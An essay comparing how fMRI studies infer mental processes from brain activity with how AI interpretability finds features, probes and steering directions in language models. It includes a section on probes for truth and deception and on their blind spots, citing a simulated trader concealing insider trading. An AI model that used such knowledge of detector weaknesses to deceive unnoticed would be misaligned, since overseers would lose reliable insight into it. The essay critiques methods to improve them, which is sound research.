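# Inferring mental processes from brain activity: what went wrong, and whether AI interpretability repeats it

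## How a theory of the mind becomes a claim about a brain or a network

Cognitive neuroscience is the study of how the brain carries out mental processes such as understanding a sentence, expecting a reward or working out what somebody else believes. Psychologists had names and theories for most of these processes long before anyone could look for them in a living brain. Since the early 1990s, researchers have usually looked for them with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen while a person does a task in a scanner. They have used it to link many psychological terms to places in the brain. Some of those links held up, but others turned out to come from the way the researchers had searched, and they took years to work out how.

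Researchers in AI interpretability, who try to explain what happens inside artificial neural networks, now run similar searches. They look inside language models for grammar, emotions and theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe. Safety is one motive. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition among the field's goals. Whether these searches will go wrong in the same ways depends on what brain researchers and interpretability researchers each have to work with.

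### What the scanner measures

When neurons in one spot become more active, they use more oxygen, and nearby vessels widen and bring in more fresh blood than the neurons need. Oxygen-rich blood disturbs the scanner's magnetic field less than oxygen-poor blood does, so the signal from that spot rises. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Soares, Magalhães and colleagues, 2016) describes a slow response that peaks about five to six seconds after a stimulus, returns to its starting level after about twelve, and dips slightly below that level before settling. The review *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations* reports that the signal tracks incoming and local processing more closely than the spikes that neurons send over long distances.

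The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and returns one number for each, typically every two seconds. In Gao, Cheung and colleagues (2026), *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks*, a voxel measured 2.1 by 2.1 by 4 millimetres, enough to hold roughly a million neurons. *fMRI Beyond the Clinic* compares a slightly smaller voxel to a grain of rice and estimates that a brain contains about 150,000 of them.

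It is still unclear how well this signal reflects neural activity. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, measured blood flow and oxygen use alongside the ordinary signal in 40 people who did mental arithmetic, recalled their own past or rested. In about 40% of the voxels where the signal changed significantly, oxygen use had moved in the opposite direction. A standard model of the blood response shows how this can happen. If neurons use 23% more oxygen while blood flow rises by only 5%, the blood there ends up with less oxygen and the signal falls, although the neurons are working harder. Averaged over the regions where the signal rose, blood flow and oxygen use also rose, roughly as textbooks predict, but the regions where the signal fell showed no matching drop. Interpretations of increases over whole regions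 are therefore more reliable than interpretations of decreases or single voxels.

### From a task to a map

The signal from one voxel means little by itself, because the whole brain is always active and much of what the scanner picks up is noise. Researchers therefore compare a condition that should engage the process of interest with a control condition that is otherwise similar, and look for voxels whose signal differs between the two. This difference is called a contrast.

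Gao and colleagues scanned 52 people while they read ordinary twelve-word sentences, such as "Knowledge gained from studying earthquake waves has been applied in various fields", and lists of pronounceable nonwords, one of which began "knornepts gowled tror chovying". The nonword lists have no meaning or grammar. Words and nonwords appeared one at a time for 400 milliseconds each, so that the visual demands were about the same. Because the blood response takes seconds, the responses to successive words blur together, so the researchers grouped three sentences or three nonword lists into a block. Each run had eight blocks of each kind, with pauses in between.

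For every voxel the analysis then fits an equation of this form:

signal(t) = β₁·x₁(t) + β₂·x₂(t) + nuisance terms + noise

Here x₁(t) is the expected time course of a voxel that responds only to sentences. It is on during sentence blocks and off otherwise, smeared out by the delay of the blood response. The curve x₂(t) is the equivalent for nonwords. The nuisance terms account for head movement and slow drift in the scanner. The fit estimates β₁ and β₂, the sizes of the voxel's responses to sentences and nonwords. Dividing the contrast, β₁ − β₂, by its standard error gives a single score per voxel. The familiar picture of a brain with bright patches shows the voxels with the highest scores in colour, but the dark voxels are active too.

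Researchers choose the cutoff between bright and dark voxels on such a map. In *Probabilistic atlas for the language network based on precision fMRI data*, Lipkin, Tuckute and colleagues (2022) collected maps from 806 people and marked the top 10% of voxels in each. They then overlaid the maps to calculate, for each location, the share of people in whom it belongs to the language areas. These areas sit in somewhat different places in different people, so the same coordinate can fall inside the language network in one person and inside another network in someone else. Many laboratories therefore first run a short standard contrast, called a localizer, in each participant and study only the voxels it picks out. This works well for language. Gao and colleagues ran their contrast with six tasks, ranging from little more than reading to answering questions about the content, and it picked out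 the same voxels in a given person each time.

In forward inference, a researcher sets a task, assumes that it engages process X, and sees where brain activity rises. The experiment estimates how probable the activity is given the process. Most of what people want to know about minds requires reverse inference, which goes from the activity to the probability of the process. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data*, an article on legal and social uses of brain data, gives the example of anxiety. A study may find a pattern of activity in people who report being anxious, but one can conclude from the pattern that someone is anxious only if other states do not also produce it. A contrast does not justify this conclusion because, as *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images* points out, the standard analysis gives no evidence that an area responds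 only to the process under study.

### The parts of a network

A language model takes in text as short pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Each entry in the list is a unit, which many papers call a neuron. Some units have an obvious function. For example, unit 447 of layer 4c in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 detects cars. This example comes from *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher and co-founder of the AI company Anthropic.

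Many units are messier, and respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis: a network can represent more concepts than it has units if each concept has its own direction, that is, its own pattern across many units, and if only a few concepts are present at a time. A direction that researchers treat as standing for one concept is a feature. To find features they train a second, small network, a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns the list of activations a into a much longer list f of feature strengths, and its decoder tries to rebuild a from f. In a common version:

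f = ReLU(W·a + b)  and  â = D·f + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises ‖a − â‖² + λ·Σfᵢ, where the first term penalises differences between a and its copy â, and the second penalises many features being on at once. After training, each column of D is the direction of one feature. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) used an autoencoder that split one layer of Google's Gemma 2 model into about 16,000 features.

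This process doesn't label the features it finds, so a person or another language model has to read the passages on which each feature is most active and write a label for it. The autoencoder's copy of the activations is also inexact. Sharkey and colleagues cite a trial in which researchers replaced real activations in GPT-4 with the output of an autoencoder of 16 million features. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. The features found also depend on the training text. Autoencoders trained on chats have a good feature for refusing harmful requests, which those trained on general text tend to lack.

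A researcher using a probe starts with a concept. She collects examples that have it and examples that do not, then trains a simple classifier to tell them apart from the activations alone. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) describes such classifiers for parts of speech in the layers of Meta's Llama-3 model. A high score shows that a classifier can find the information in the activations, but the network may not use it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces this gap between finding information and showing that the network uses it through both neuroscience and interpretability.

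Researchers can learn more by intervening in the system. Ablation means switching a part off, for instance by setting it to zero. In the Llama-3 experiments, ablating the units most closely tied to verbs changed the part-of-speech tag in 46.3% of cases, compared with 4.5% for random units. Steering means adding a direction v to the activations while the model runs, so that a becomes a + αv, where α sets the strength. In 2024 Anthropic briefly released a version of its model Claude with the activations for the Golden Gate Bridge turned far up. The conference report *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026) describes how the model brought the conversation round to the bridge whatever people asked it.

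A steering direction need not come from an autoencoder. For its emotion experiments, *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) used 500 sentences expressing an emotion such as joy and 500 drawn from five other emotions. The simplest way to get a direction from two such sets is to average the activations over each set and subtract one average from the other. Brain mapping uses the same operation.

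### Where the theory comes in

The quantity β₁ − β₂ is a difference between responses to two lists of stimuli, and a steering direction is often just a difference between two averages. Nothing in these equations refers to a mind. Researchers take words such as "language" and "joy" from psychology.

Theory of mind shows how a psychological theory becomes a claim about the brain. Psychologists hold that people keep track of what others believe separately from how things are, and this gives the researcher a process to look for. The theory also suggests the stimuli. If there is a special process for beliefs, it should be more active when a story depends on somebody's false belief than when it depends on, for example, an out-of-date photograph, although both stories require the reader to keep a false picture of the world apart from the true one. The localizer in *Differential Tracking of Linguistic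 vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli* makes this comparison, using short stories about false mental states and false physical ones. Some voxels respond more to the belief stories, and the researcher calls them the theory-of-mind network. The name also comes from the theory, but this is harder to notice because by then the name looks like a finding.

It would be hard to work without a theory of the mind, because nobody can inspect 16 million features with no idea of what to look for. A theory can also yield predictions that might fail. *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* (2025) starts from a clinical theory in which the symptoms of mental disorder activate one another. The researchers had models answer 30 questions about symptoms over 50 rounds, with each answer based only on the previous round's answers to the other 29. They then altered one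 internal symptom representation during the first 25 rounds to see whether the change spread to the rest, which they would have had no reason to expect without the theory.

The stimuli may differ in some way that the theory does not mention. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, objects that studies reporting "emotion circuits" in language models all relied on texts containing explicit emotion words, so the circuits might be detecting words such as "devastated" rather than the emotions themselves. The concept may also be the wrong one. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. People might do such sums by carrying, but the network used a Fourier transform, a method built on waves, so a search for carrying would have been looking for the wrong process. Researchers understood the network's method only in retrospect.

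Even when a finding is sound, its label can imply more than the finding shows. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In ordinary speech, an emotion word such as "afraid" usually describes a state that lasts for a while. The representations in Claude follow whichever emotion is relevant to the present point in the text, and the researchers found no sign of a lasting emotional state in the model's activity.

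### Access to the two systems

In most respects a network is much easier to study than a brain, for reasons Olah's essay lists. A researcher can record every unit without noise while the network processes millions of inputs, and the units will be unchanged the next day. Gao and colleagues had only two runs of six to eight minutes per task from each participant, and they had to exclude six other people, including three for moving their heads too much and two for drowsiness. The strength of every connection in a network is also known, whereas even a complete wiring diagram of a brain would lack the strengths. A researcher can switch off any unit in a network and switch it back on a second later. Neuroscientists can silence chosen neurons in animals, but in people they depend largely on injuries, which rarely damage only the part they want to study.

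One control is possible with a network but not with a brain. A network's weights are numbers in a file, so a researcher can scramble them and run the same analysis on the scrambled copy, which has the same architecture but has learned nothing. If the structure also appears in the copy, the method produced it.

Some of these advantages are smaller than they look. Outsiders can study the same network only if its developer publishes the weights, and Anthropic has not done so for Claude. Activations can be measured exactly, but features are estimates with errors, a little like the blood signal. The Stanford Luo Lab's *how emotions affect llms* also describes language models as systems whose components can all be inspected, although the principles by which they work together remain unclear.

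Forward inference assumes that the task engages the process being studied, and this assumption is safer for brains than for language models. When a person in a scanner reads a sentence about earthquakes, nobody seriously doubts that they understand it, and the only question is where in the brain this happens. But people often dispute whether a language model processing a story about a false belief does anything like attributing beliefs.

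A careful search therefore takes several steps. The researcher chooses a concept, builds a contrast for it, and tests the methods on a machine that people already understand, as researchers once did with a microprocessor. She selects voxels, units or features with one set of data and tests claims about them with another, because using the same data for both is circular analysis. She also repeats the whole procedure on a system in which the structure cannot exist. She then infers a mental process from an active brain region, or the state of a model from a labelled feature, and runs experiments that change a part to learn what it does. The search for a theory-of-mind network in language models has been through several of these steps, which makes it a useful case for seeing which failures of brain mapping recur.

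## Choosing the concept and building a contrast for it

To find working memory in the brain, researchers first have to decide what it is, and psychologists do not agree. Poldrack and Yarkoni (2015), in *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies*, collected four definitions from published papers. One defines working memory as the active maintenance of a limited amount of information. Another adds manipulating that information and using it to guide behaviour. A third describes a hypothetical system that gives ongoing mental processes access to what they need, and a fourth covers memorising, retrieving and using information for a limited time. Silently repeating a phone number meets the first definition but perhaps not the second. Two laboratories using different definitions can therefore report different brain areas for "working memory" without either being wrong.

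Researchers who call something a "working memory task" are claiming, probably without noticing, that it isolates one particular process. Poldrack and Yarkoni found the phrase in the titles or abstracts of more than 1,800 papers. In 99 abstracts the task was the N-back, in which people say whether the current item matches the one shown N steps earlier. Psychologists seriously doubt that the N-back measures working memory at all.

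Poldrack and Yarkoni want psychologists to build a cognitive ontology, a formal list of the mental processes they assume exist, the relations among them, and the tasks that engage them. Biologists began a similar list for genes and cells in the late 1990s, and anyone can now look up what a given term covers. Psychology's equivalent is a project called the Cognitive Atlas. Researchers can use such a list to see that they are defining working memory differently, though not to decide which definition is right.

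### Do the categories match the brain?

A precise definition may still describe something the brain does not treat as a unit. Klein's *Cognitive Ontology and Region- versus Network-oriented Analyses* discusses a patch on the underside of the left hemisphere that is more active when people look at words than when they look at checkerboards. Researchers named it the visual word form area, but it also responds when people name pictures or colours and when they read Braille.

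The neuroscientists Cathy Price and Karl Friston suggested in 2005 that such labels are too specific, and that a more abstract one, such as "sensorimotor integration", would describe what the patch does every time. Klein objects that nearly all of the cortex integrates sensation and movement in some sense, so the label is compatible with any theory of reading, or of anything else. He compares the patch to the pistons of a truck with an engine brake. The pistons normally drive the truck, but when the brake is on they compress air and slow it down. The only description that covers both is that pistons speed the truck up, slow it down or keep its speed steady, which is true of everything under the hood.

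Klein would rather keep the specific functions and tie each to a context. If a region does F in context C, and the present task belongs to C, then activity in the region is a sign of F. The argument is valid, but a researcher can use it only if she knows which tasks share a context, and researchers often disagree about that. Nancy Kanwisher's group compared faces with houses, found a region that responded more to faces, and concluded that the brain has a specialised face module. Alumit Ishai's group made the same comparison but attributed the difference to varying demands on a single recognition process. The two groups disagreed about whether looking at a face and looking at a house are the same task.

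Brain data can sometimes help with this. Klein describes a pooled analysis by Agatha Lenartowicz and colleagues of four supposed parts of cognitive control: response selection, response inhibition, working memory and task switching. They trained a classifier to tell the activity patterns apart. Most were fairly distinct, but the classifier was much worse at separating task switching from the others, which is some reason to drop it from the list. The distinct patterns still overlapped, so even the other three categories did not occupy separate brain regions.

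Buzsáki (2020), in *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem*, an essay he wrote in 2001, goes further and objects to starting from psychological words at all. If we scan people acting greedily and find three active sites, he argues, we have learned only that three sites change when people follow certain instructions. Someone else can say that the task measured stinginess or selfishness, and no experiment will settle the dispute, because nobody agreed beforehand on what "greed" covers or what result would show that it is absent. Buzsáki would start from brain mechanisms and derive a new vocabulary for behaviour from them.

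Poeppel and Adolfi (2020), in *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, reply that his examples are too easy to criticize. Greed and volition are everyday words, and cognitive scientists have already broken many such words down into more specific parts. Researchers on spoken language work with syllables, morphemes and the distinctive features of speech sounds, each supported by evidence from many languages, children learning to speak and brain injuries. The hard part is to align these units with the units of neurobiology, and neither set should automatically take priority. They also doubt that anyone starts from the brain alone. Nobody would have measured the varying lengths of axons in one nucleus of the barn owl's brain without already knowing that owls locate sounds in the dark.

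I think one of Buzsáki's own examples supports them on this last point. His teacher Endre Grastyán studied theta, a rhythm in the hippocampus, in cats and linked it to orienting towards a stimulus, while Cornelius Vanderwolf studied it in rats and linked it to voluntary movement. Both men started from a well-defined brain signal and still disagreed about whether it had to do with input or output.

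The critics have a stronger case on emotion than on syllables. Pessoa, Medina and Desfilis (2022), in *Refocusing neuroscience*, call standard mental terms "epistemically sterile". One of their main examples is the amygdala, which textbooks often treat as part of an emotional brain. Part of the amygdala connects with all the major divisions of the cortex and related structures, which is hard to reconcile with a single function such as detecting danger.

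Piai, Madan and Francken (2025) note in *Language and/or memory* that, twenty years after Price and Friston's proposal, researchers still don't agree on the right list of mental capacities, or even on whether language and memory are separate. Three people with severe amnesia, whose language seemed normal on standard tests, named fewer pictures correctly than healthy people did, which raises the question of whether word-finding is a kind of memory. Piai and colleagues explain why more scans may not answer it. Even if we decide that two tasks measure the same capacity when they engage the same neural mechanism, two mechanisms can look identical in fMRI and different in electrical recordings. To choose between these levels of detail, we have to go back to what we thought the capacity was.

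People who search language models for honesty, deception or belief are using words much more like "greed" than like "syllable".

### Subtraction

Once a researcher has chosen a concept, she needs two conditions that differ only in whether the mental process it names takes place. Franciscus Donders used such a contrast in the nineteenth century. He timed people making a simple response and people who first had to choose between responses, and treated the extra time as the duration of the choice. Alexander, Trengove and van Leeuwen (2015), in *Donders is dead*, call this subtraction a central tenet of cognitive neuroscience.

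Let c be the activity due to everything the two conditions share, such as seeing the screen and pressing a button, and let p be the activity due to the process of interest. Then

activity in A = c + p

activity in B = c

A − B = p

This works only if adding the process leaves everything else as it was, an assumption known as pure insertion. If the addition changes the shared activity from c to c′, the subtraction gives

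A − B = p + (c′ − c)

and the scanner returns only the sum.

Poldrack and Yarkoni think the assumption is false in many cases, perhaps most. In their simple example, people watch pictures in one condition, and in the other they watch the same pictures and press a button whenever a new one appears. The two conditions should differ only in the activity for planning and making a movement. But people who have to respond watch more closely, so activity in visual areas changes too. The same problem arises when an experiment varies the amount of a process instead of adding one. With more items to remember, some people start to feel bad about failing, and the map then includes activity related to their distress.

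A contrast can also mislead when one condition takes longer than the other, because the blood signal adds up over the seconds an area is working. The longer condition produces more signal, so an area can seem to carry out the process being studied only because the task was slow.

A common remedy is to use several control conditions, each matching the condition of interest in a different way. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, a guide to a related method that measures blood oxygen with light, also describes the reverse design, in which two tasks share the process but have different inputs and outputs. The researcher then looks for activity common to both. For example, an area that responds to beliefs in both written stories and silent films is unlikely to be responding to the wording.

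### Forty stories

The contrast between false beliefs and false photographs is worth examining closely because the researchers who made it did so themselves. *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking* includes a matched pair of stories, each followed by a question, and only the first question is about what somebody thinks. In the first story, Julia sees the ice cream van go to the lake but does not see it turn off to the town hall, and the question is where she will look for it. In the control story, Julia photographs the van in front of the pond, and the van moves to the market place while the picture is being developed. The question is where the van is in the picture.

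The stories also differ in what makes them "false". *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks* points out that Julia and the reader disagree about where the van is now. The photograph correctly shows where the van used to be. So even in a well-matched pair, a region that is more active during the belief story might be responding to a conflict between two views of the present.

In *fMRI item analysis in a theory of mind task*, Dodell-Feder, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2010) scanned 62 people reading 20 stories of each kind. Each story appeared for ten seconds, followed by a true-or-false statement. They first tested whether the result depended on a few unusual stories. The usual analysis checks whether an effect is consistent across people but not across stories, so two unusual belief stories could produce an apparent preference for beliefs in general. When they treated the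 stories as a sample too, the familiar theory-of-mind regions still showed the effect, but six others no longer did, including the left temporal pole and part of the left frontal lobe.

They then scored every story on 19 features, including its length, the number of people in it, how easy it was to read, how often it used verbs such as "think" and "want", and how much it made readers think about deception, social status or physical causes. For each region, they tested which features best predicted its response to the individual stories, and they included the story's label, belief or photograph, as a possible predictor.

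| Region | Best predictor of its response | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Right temporo-parietal junction | Belief or photograph story | 47.0% |
| Left temporo-parietal junction | Belief or photograph story | 33.3% |
| Precuneus | Number of people in the story | 51.9% |
| Right superior temporal sulcus | How much readers thought about someone's mental states | 44.8% |
| Right temporal pole | Number of words | 25.6% |
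| Two medial prefrontal regions | None | – |

Belief stories have more people in them, and when two predictors are correlated, this type of regression attributes the effect to whichever predicts the response slightly better. Forty stories are too few to separate the two, so the table doesn't establish that the precuneus responds to the number of people, or what else it might respond to. It does show that, for the precuneus, the contrast was never only about beliefs. The result for the two temporo-parietal regions is more reassuring, since the researchers included 19 other explanations in the analysis and none was selected.

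The average over 20 stories hides problems with individual stories. The belief story with the weakest response in the right temporo-parietal junction was about Jeff, who is colour-blind and puts on a pink shirt instead of a white one. It scored −0.059, while a photograph story about a traffic camera scored 0.241. The statement after Jeff's story was about the shirt's real colour, so a reader could judge it without considering what Jeff thought.

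Few of the stories described true beliefs, desires or emotions, which are also part of theory of mind. Spunt and Adolphs (2014) regard the theory-of-mind network itself as an abstraction that researchers get by pooling studies that used different tasks. *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory‐of‐mind in brain and behaviour* adds that the stories reliably activate the network, but that nobody had validated them as a measure of how well a person reasons about false beliefs.

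### Localizers

The same brain area sits in somewhat different places in different people, so averaging a contrast over a group blurs neighbouring areas together. *What are the advantages of functional localizers over traditional group-averaging methods?*, from EvLab, a language laboratory at MIT, identifies this poor alignment as the key problem with group averaging. More elaborate methods of warping brains into a common shape reduce the misalignment but do not remove it.

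Running a localizer in each participant avoids the problem. Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher (2006, *Divide and conquer*) point out that a few minutes of scanning are enough to find many functionally distinct regions in any normal person. Researchers can then study new questions about the same region in every participant, and different laboratories can compare results. Dodell-Feder and colleagues shortened the theory-of-mind version to five minutes by keeping only the five belief stories with the strongest responses and the five photograph stories with the weakest, and it worked in the two people they tested. Researchers have since used similar stories to pick out units in language models.

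Saxe and colleagues were answering a critique by Friston and colleagues, who held that a localizer is part of a larger experiment, run separately. If the researcher includes the localizing comparison in the main experiment, she can see whether the region's preference changes with the task. If she runs it separately, she has to assume that it does not, and she may miss what happens outside the region she has marked out. In their commentary on Saxe and colleagues' defence, Friston and Henson (2006) expected imaging practice to settle the argument.

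Research with localizers has largely answered both worries. For language, the sentence-and-nonword localizer described in the previous section answers the worry about context, because it picked out the same voxels in each person across six tasks. The worry about missing things has led to better practice. According to EvLab's *How do functional localizers work?*, the laboratory always adds a whole-brain analysis in each person, which can reveal activity outside the localized regions or structure within them.

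One critic, Hanson (2022), reports in *The Failure of Blobology* that the coordinates of the "face area" depended on who was looking for it. The locations found by laboratories at MIT and the US National Institutes of Health typically differed by 9 to 10 millimetres in height, and students kept using their laboratory's procedure after they left. This is an opinion piece, and part of the evidence is anecdotal. Still, it shows that a localizer finds whatever responds to its contrast, and that even very reliable results from a good contrast are not evidence that the region has been named correctly.

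### The same subtraction in a network

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) deliberately adopted this approach in *Representation Engineering*. They named their procedure linear artificial tomography, after brain scanning, and gave it the steps of an imaging study: design a stimulus and a task, record the activity, and fit a linear model. To look for honesty in a language model's activations, they gave the model the same statements twice, telling it once to pretend to be an honest person and once to pretend to be a dishonest one. They subtracted one set of activations from the other pair by pair and took the direction along which these differences varied most. They used movement along this direction to measure the model's honesty, and adding the direction to the activations changed how honestly the model answered.

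Many researchers now use the simpler difference between two averages. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) automated almost all of the work. The user describes a trait, such as sycophancy, in a sentence or two. A language model then writes questions to ask and instructions that encourage or discourage the trait. The model under study answers under both kinds of instruction, and a judge model discards answers that don't match the instruction given. The vector for the trait is the difference between the model's average activations for the two sets of answers.

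This subtraction has the same weakness as Donders's, because the vector includes everything that differs on average between the two conditions. A model told to act dishonestly has the word "dishonest" in its context, is playing a part and is obeying a request. It is also not deceiving the user, who asked for the falsehood. The vector may contain all of this, and testing it on more examples of the same kind will not reveal the problem, even if it scores well.

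Interpretability researchers can test many more stories than neuroscientists can. With 40 stories, Dodell-Feder and colleagues could not separate the effect of beliefs from the effect of people in the stories, and a participant won't stay in a scanner for 4,000. A language model can process 4,000 in minutes, including belief stories with one character and photograph stories with five, so interpretability researchers have little excuse for leaving out the item analysis.

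### Probes for truth that found something else

Two groups showed in 2023 how far a contrast can drift from its label. Both examined contrast-consistent search, a method that Burns, Ye and colleagues had introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). The idea is to find what a model takes to be true without telling the probe any answers. Each question appears in two versions, x⁺ ending in "yes" and x⁻ ending in "no". The probe p gives each version a number between 0 and 1, and training minimises

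[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term pushes the two numbers to add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second pushes them away from 0.5, because otherwise the probe could output 0.5 for everything.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that these demands do not single out truth. A probe can meet them by detecting any property that some questions have and others lack, such as containing the word "banana". Such a probe answers p(x⁺) = 1 and p(x⁻) = 0 when the property is present, and the reverse when it is absent. The two numbers always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero, its minimum.

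They then showed that this happens in practice. They added either "banana" or "shed" at random to questions about whether film reviews were positive, and the probes often sorted the questions by the added word instead of by the review's sentiment. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes tended to track her opinion. The second result is more worrying, because a model that keeps track of what people believe will have many directions that behave like truth but represent someone else's beliefs.

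In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) also tested probes trained on statements with known answers. The probes did well on sentences like those in their training data but failed on simple negations of them. A probe that had found what the model believes should also work on negated sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann add that a probe could pass many such tests by tracking a property closely related to truth, such as whether a claim is commonly believed.

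Better controls have fixed part of this problem. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) trained probes on affirmative and negated statements together. They found one direction that separates true from false in both, and another along which true and false swap ends when statements are negated. Earlier probes had mixed the two. This is a real advance, and an imaging researcher would recognise it as adding a missing control condition. It does not address the Alice example or false claims that most people believe.

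Deception is harder still, because examples of it are difficult to label. A researcher can look up whether a statement is true, but to label an answer as deceptive, she has to know that the model took something else to be true and gave the answer in order to mislead. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers currently lack examples they can label with this confidence, and that the proposed workarounds are useful but insufficient. If a researcher instructs a model to lie, its answers are easy to label, but the behaviour is close to acting. A false answer that nobody asked for might be deception, a mistake or a guess.

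In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on instructed honesty and dishonesty in Meta's Llama 3.3, then tested it on quite different cases, such as a simulated trader concealing insider trading. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive answers. I would have expected less from a direction that tracked only obedience. But people could see the deception in the text of these test cases. In *Liars' Bench*, Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) collected several kinds of lies, and the detectors they tried did worst where the transcript alone does not show whether the model lied, which is where one would want a detector.

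### What a prediction has to rule out

When the concept comes from a theory of how a whole mind is organised, the search for it can succeed too easily. One such theory is global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s to explain consciousness. In this theory, many specialised processes work in parallel and compete for a workspace that can hold only a little information at a time. Whatever enters the workspace becomes available to all the other processes.

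It is not clear that a language model has a workspace. In a transformer, the standard design, each layer reads from a shared list of numbers and adds its results to it, which resembles broadcasting. But the list is as wide as the layers, so it is not obviously a bottleneck, and later layers cannot send anything back to earlier ones while the model processes a token. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) judged the case for transformers weak. They were also unconvinced by the Perceiver, a design that passes its input through a small set of variables, although Juliani, Kanai and Sasai had argued in 2022 that it is a functional global workspace. In *A Case for AI Consciousness*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024) argued that the best candidates were language agents, programs that combine a language model with stores for memories and plans.

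These authors mostly agree about how the systems work. They disagree about how small a workspace has to be and what counts as making information available to everything. Until someone specifies both, "this network has a global workspace" is too vague to test, as is "this region does sensorimotor integration". A researcher could specify them by predicting that no more than a stated amount of information passes through a stated set of activations at once, that items compete for this limited capacity, and that erasing an item there removes it from every later process that needs it. Many networks would fail that test, so passing it would be evidence of a global workspace.

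Before collecting activations to find a direction she will call honesty, a researcher should write down what else could produce the difference she expects and what each alternative predicts. If the direction tracks falsehood, it will respond to sincere mistakes. If it tracks playing a part, it will respond to an honest answer given in the voice of a pirate. If it tracks deception, it should respond to neither of these, but it should respond to a true statement chosen to mislead. She should also say which result would make her give up the label. If she cannot think of one, she should revise the concept before building the contrast.

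## Testing the methods on a machine that is already understood

Even with a good contrast, a researcher has to trust the analysis that turns recordings into conclusions, and in brain research nobody can look up the right answer to check it. Jonas notes in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation* that we need the data to test the algorithms, but can't tell whether the data will be useful until the algorithms have been tested. Jonas and Kording (2017) avoided this problem by analysing something engineers already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, they treated a simulated computer chip from the 1970s as if it were a brain, applied the standard methods of neuroscience to it, and compared the results with the textbook account of how the chip works.

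Jonas and Kording modeled their work on Yuri Lazebnik's 2002 essay "Can a biologist fix a radio?". Lazebnik imagined biologists who collect many identical radios, shoot metal particles at them from close range, and note which damaged parts go with which faults. He tested their understanding by asking whether they could then repair a broken radio. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) reads the essay as a call for a formal language in which biologists' claims would be clear enough to be shown false. A radio is far simpler than a nervous system, so Jonas and Kording looked for a more complex machine that people still understood completely.

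### A chip with three behaviours

Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. A group called Visual6502 had removed the casing from several of these chips, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected. The group's simulation tracks the state of every transistor and is accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". The simulator was too slow for anyone to play them and had no working controls, so each behaviour was just the game starting up.

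Any student of electrical engineering can explain what the chip does. It fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch other parts on or off. If the instruction is to add, the arithmetic unit adds the numbers held in two registers, which are small stores of eight bits each. A later instruction may write the sum back to memory. The chip repeats this cycle continually. An engineer can also explain each part in terms of smaller ones. For example, the arithmetic unit contains an eight-bit adder made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, each of which is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording judged each method by whether it led towards a description like this.

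### What each method found

They began with the wiring, running an algorithm that sorts cells into types by their connections on the part of the chip that holds three of the registers. One type consisted of transistors that store a bit, two others consisted mostly of inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0, and another controlled the traffic between the registers and a shared data line. These groupings are correct. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, so the "cell types" were positions in a circuit, and no known algorithm can use such groups to work out what the circuit computes. The wiring diagram was still essential, because the simulation required it.

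For the lesion study, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the chip still drew the first picture of each game.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(These published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

Neuroscientists also study which stimuli make a neuron fire most. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a "spike" and plotted every transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn in Space Invaders. A small number of transistors spiked much more at a particular brightness. The paper shows five of them, and none has a direct role in setting brightness. Jonas and Kording suspect the correlation arises because the game's stages differ both in how bright the screen is and in what the chip is doing.

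They then looked at 64 transistors at once. Most pairs were hardly correlated, yet a model that treated the transistors as independent failed badly at predicting how many would switch together. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in groups of neurons and treated it as a clue to how neurons interact. In the chip, it comes from very simple interactions and does little to explain their purpose.

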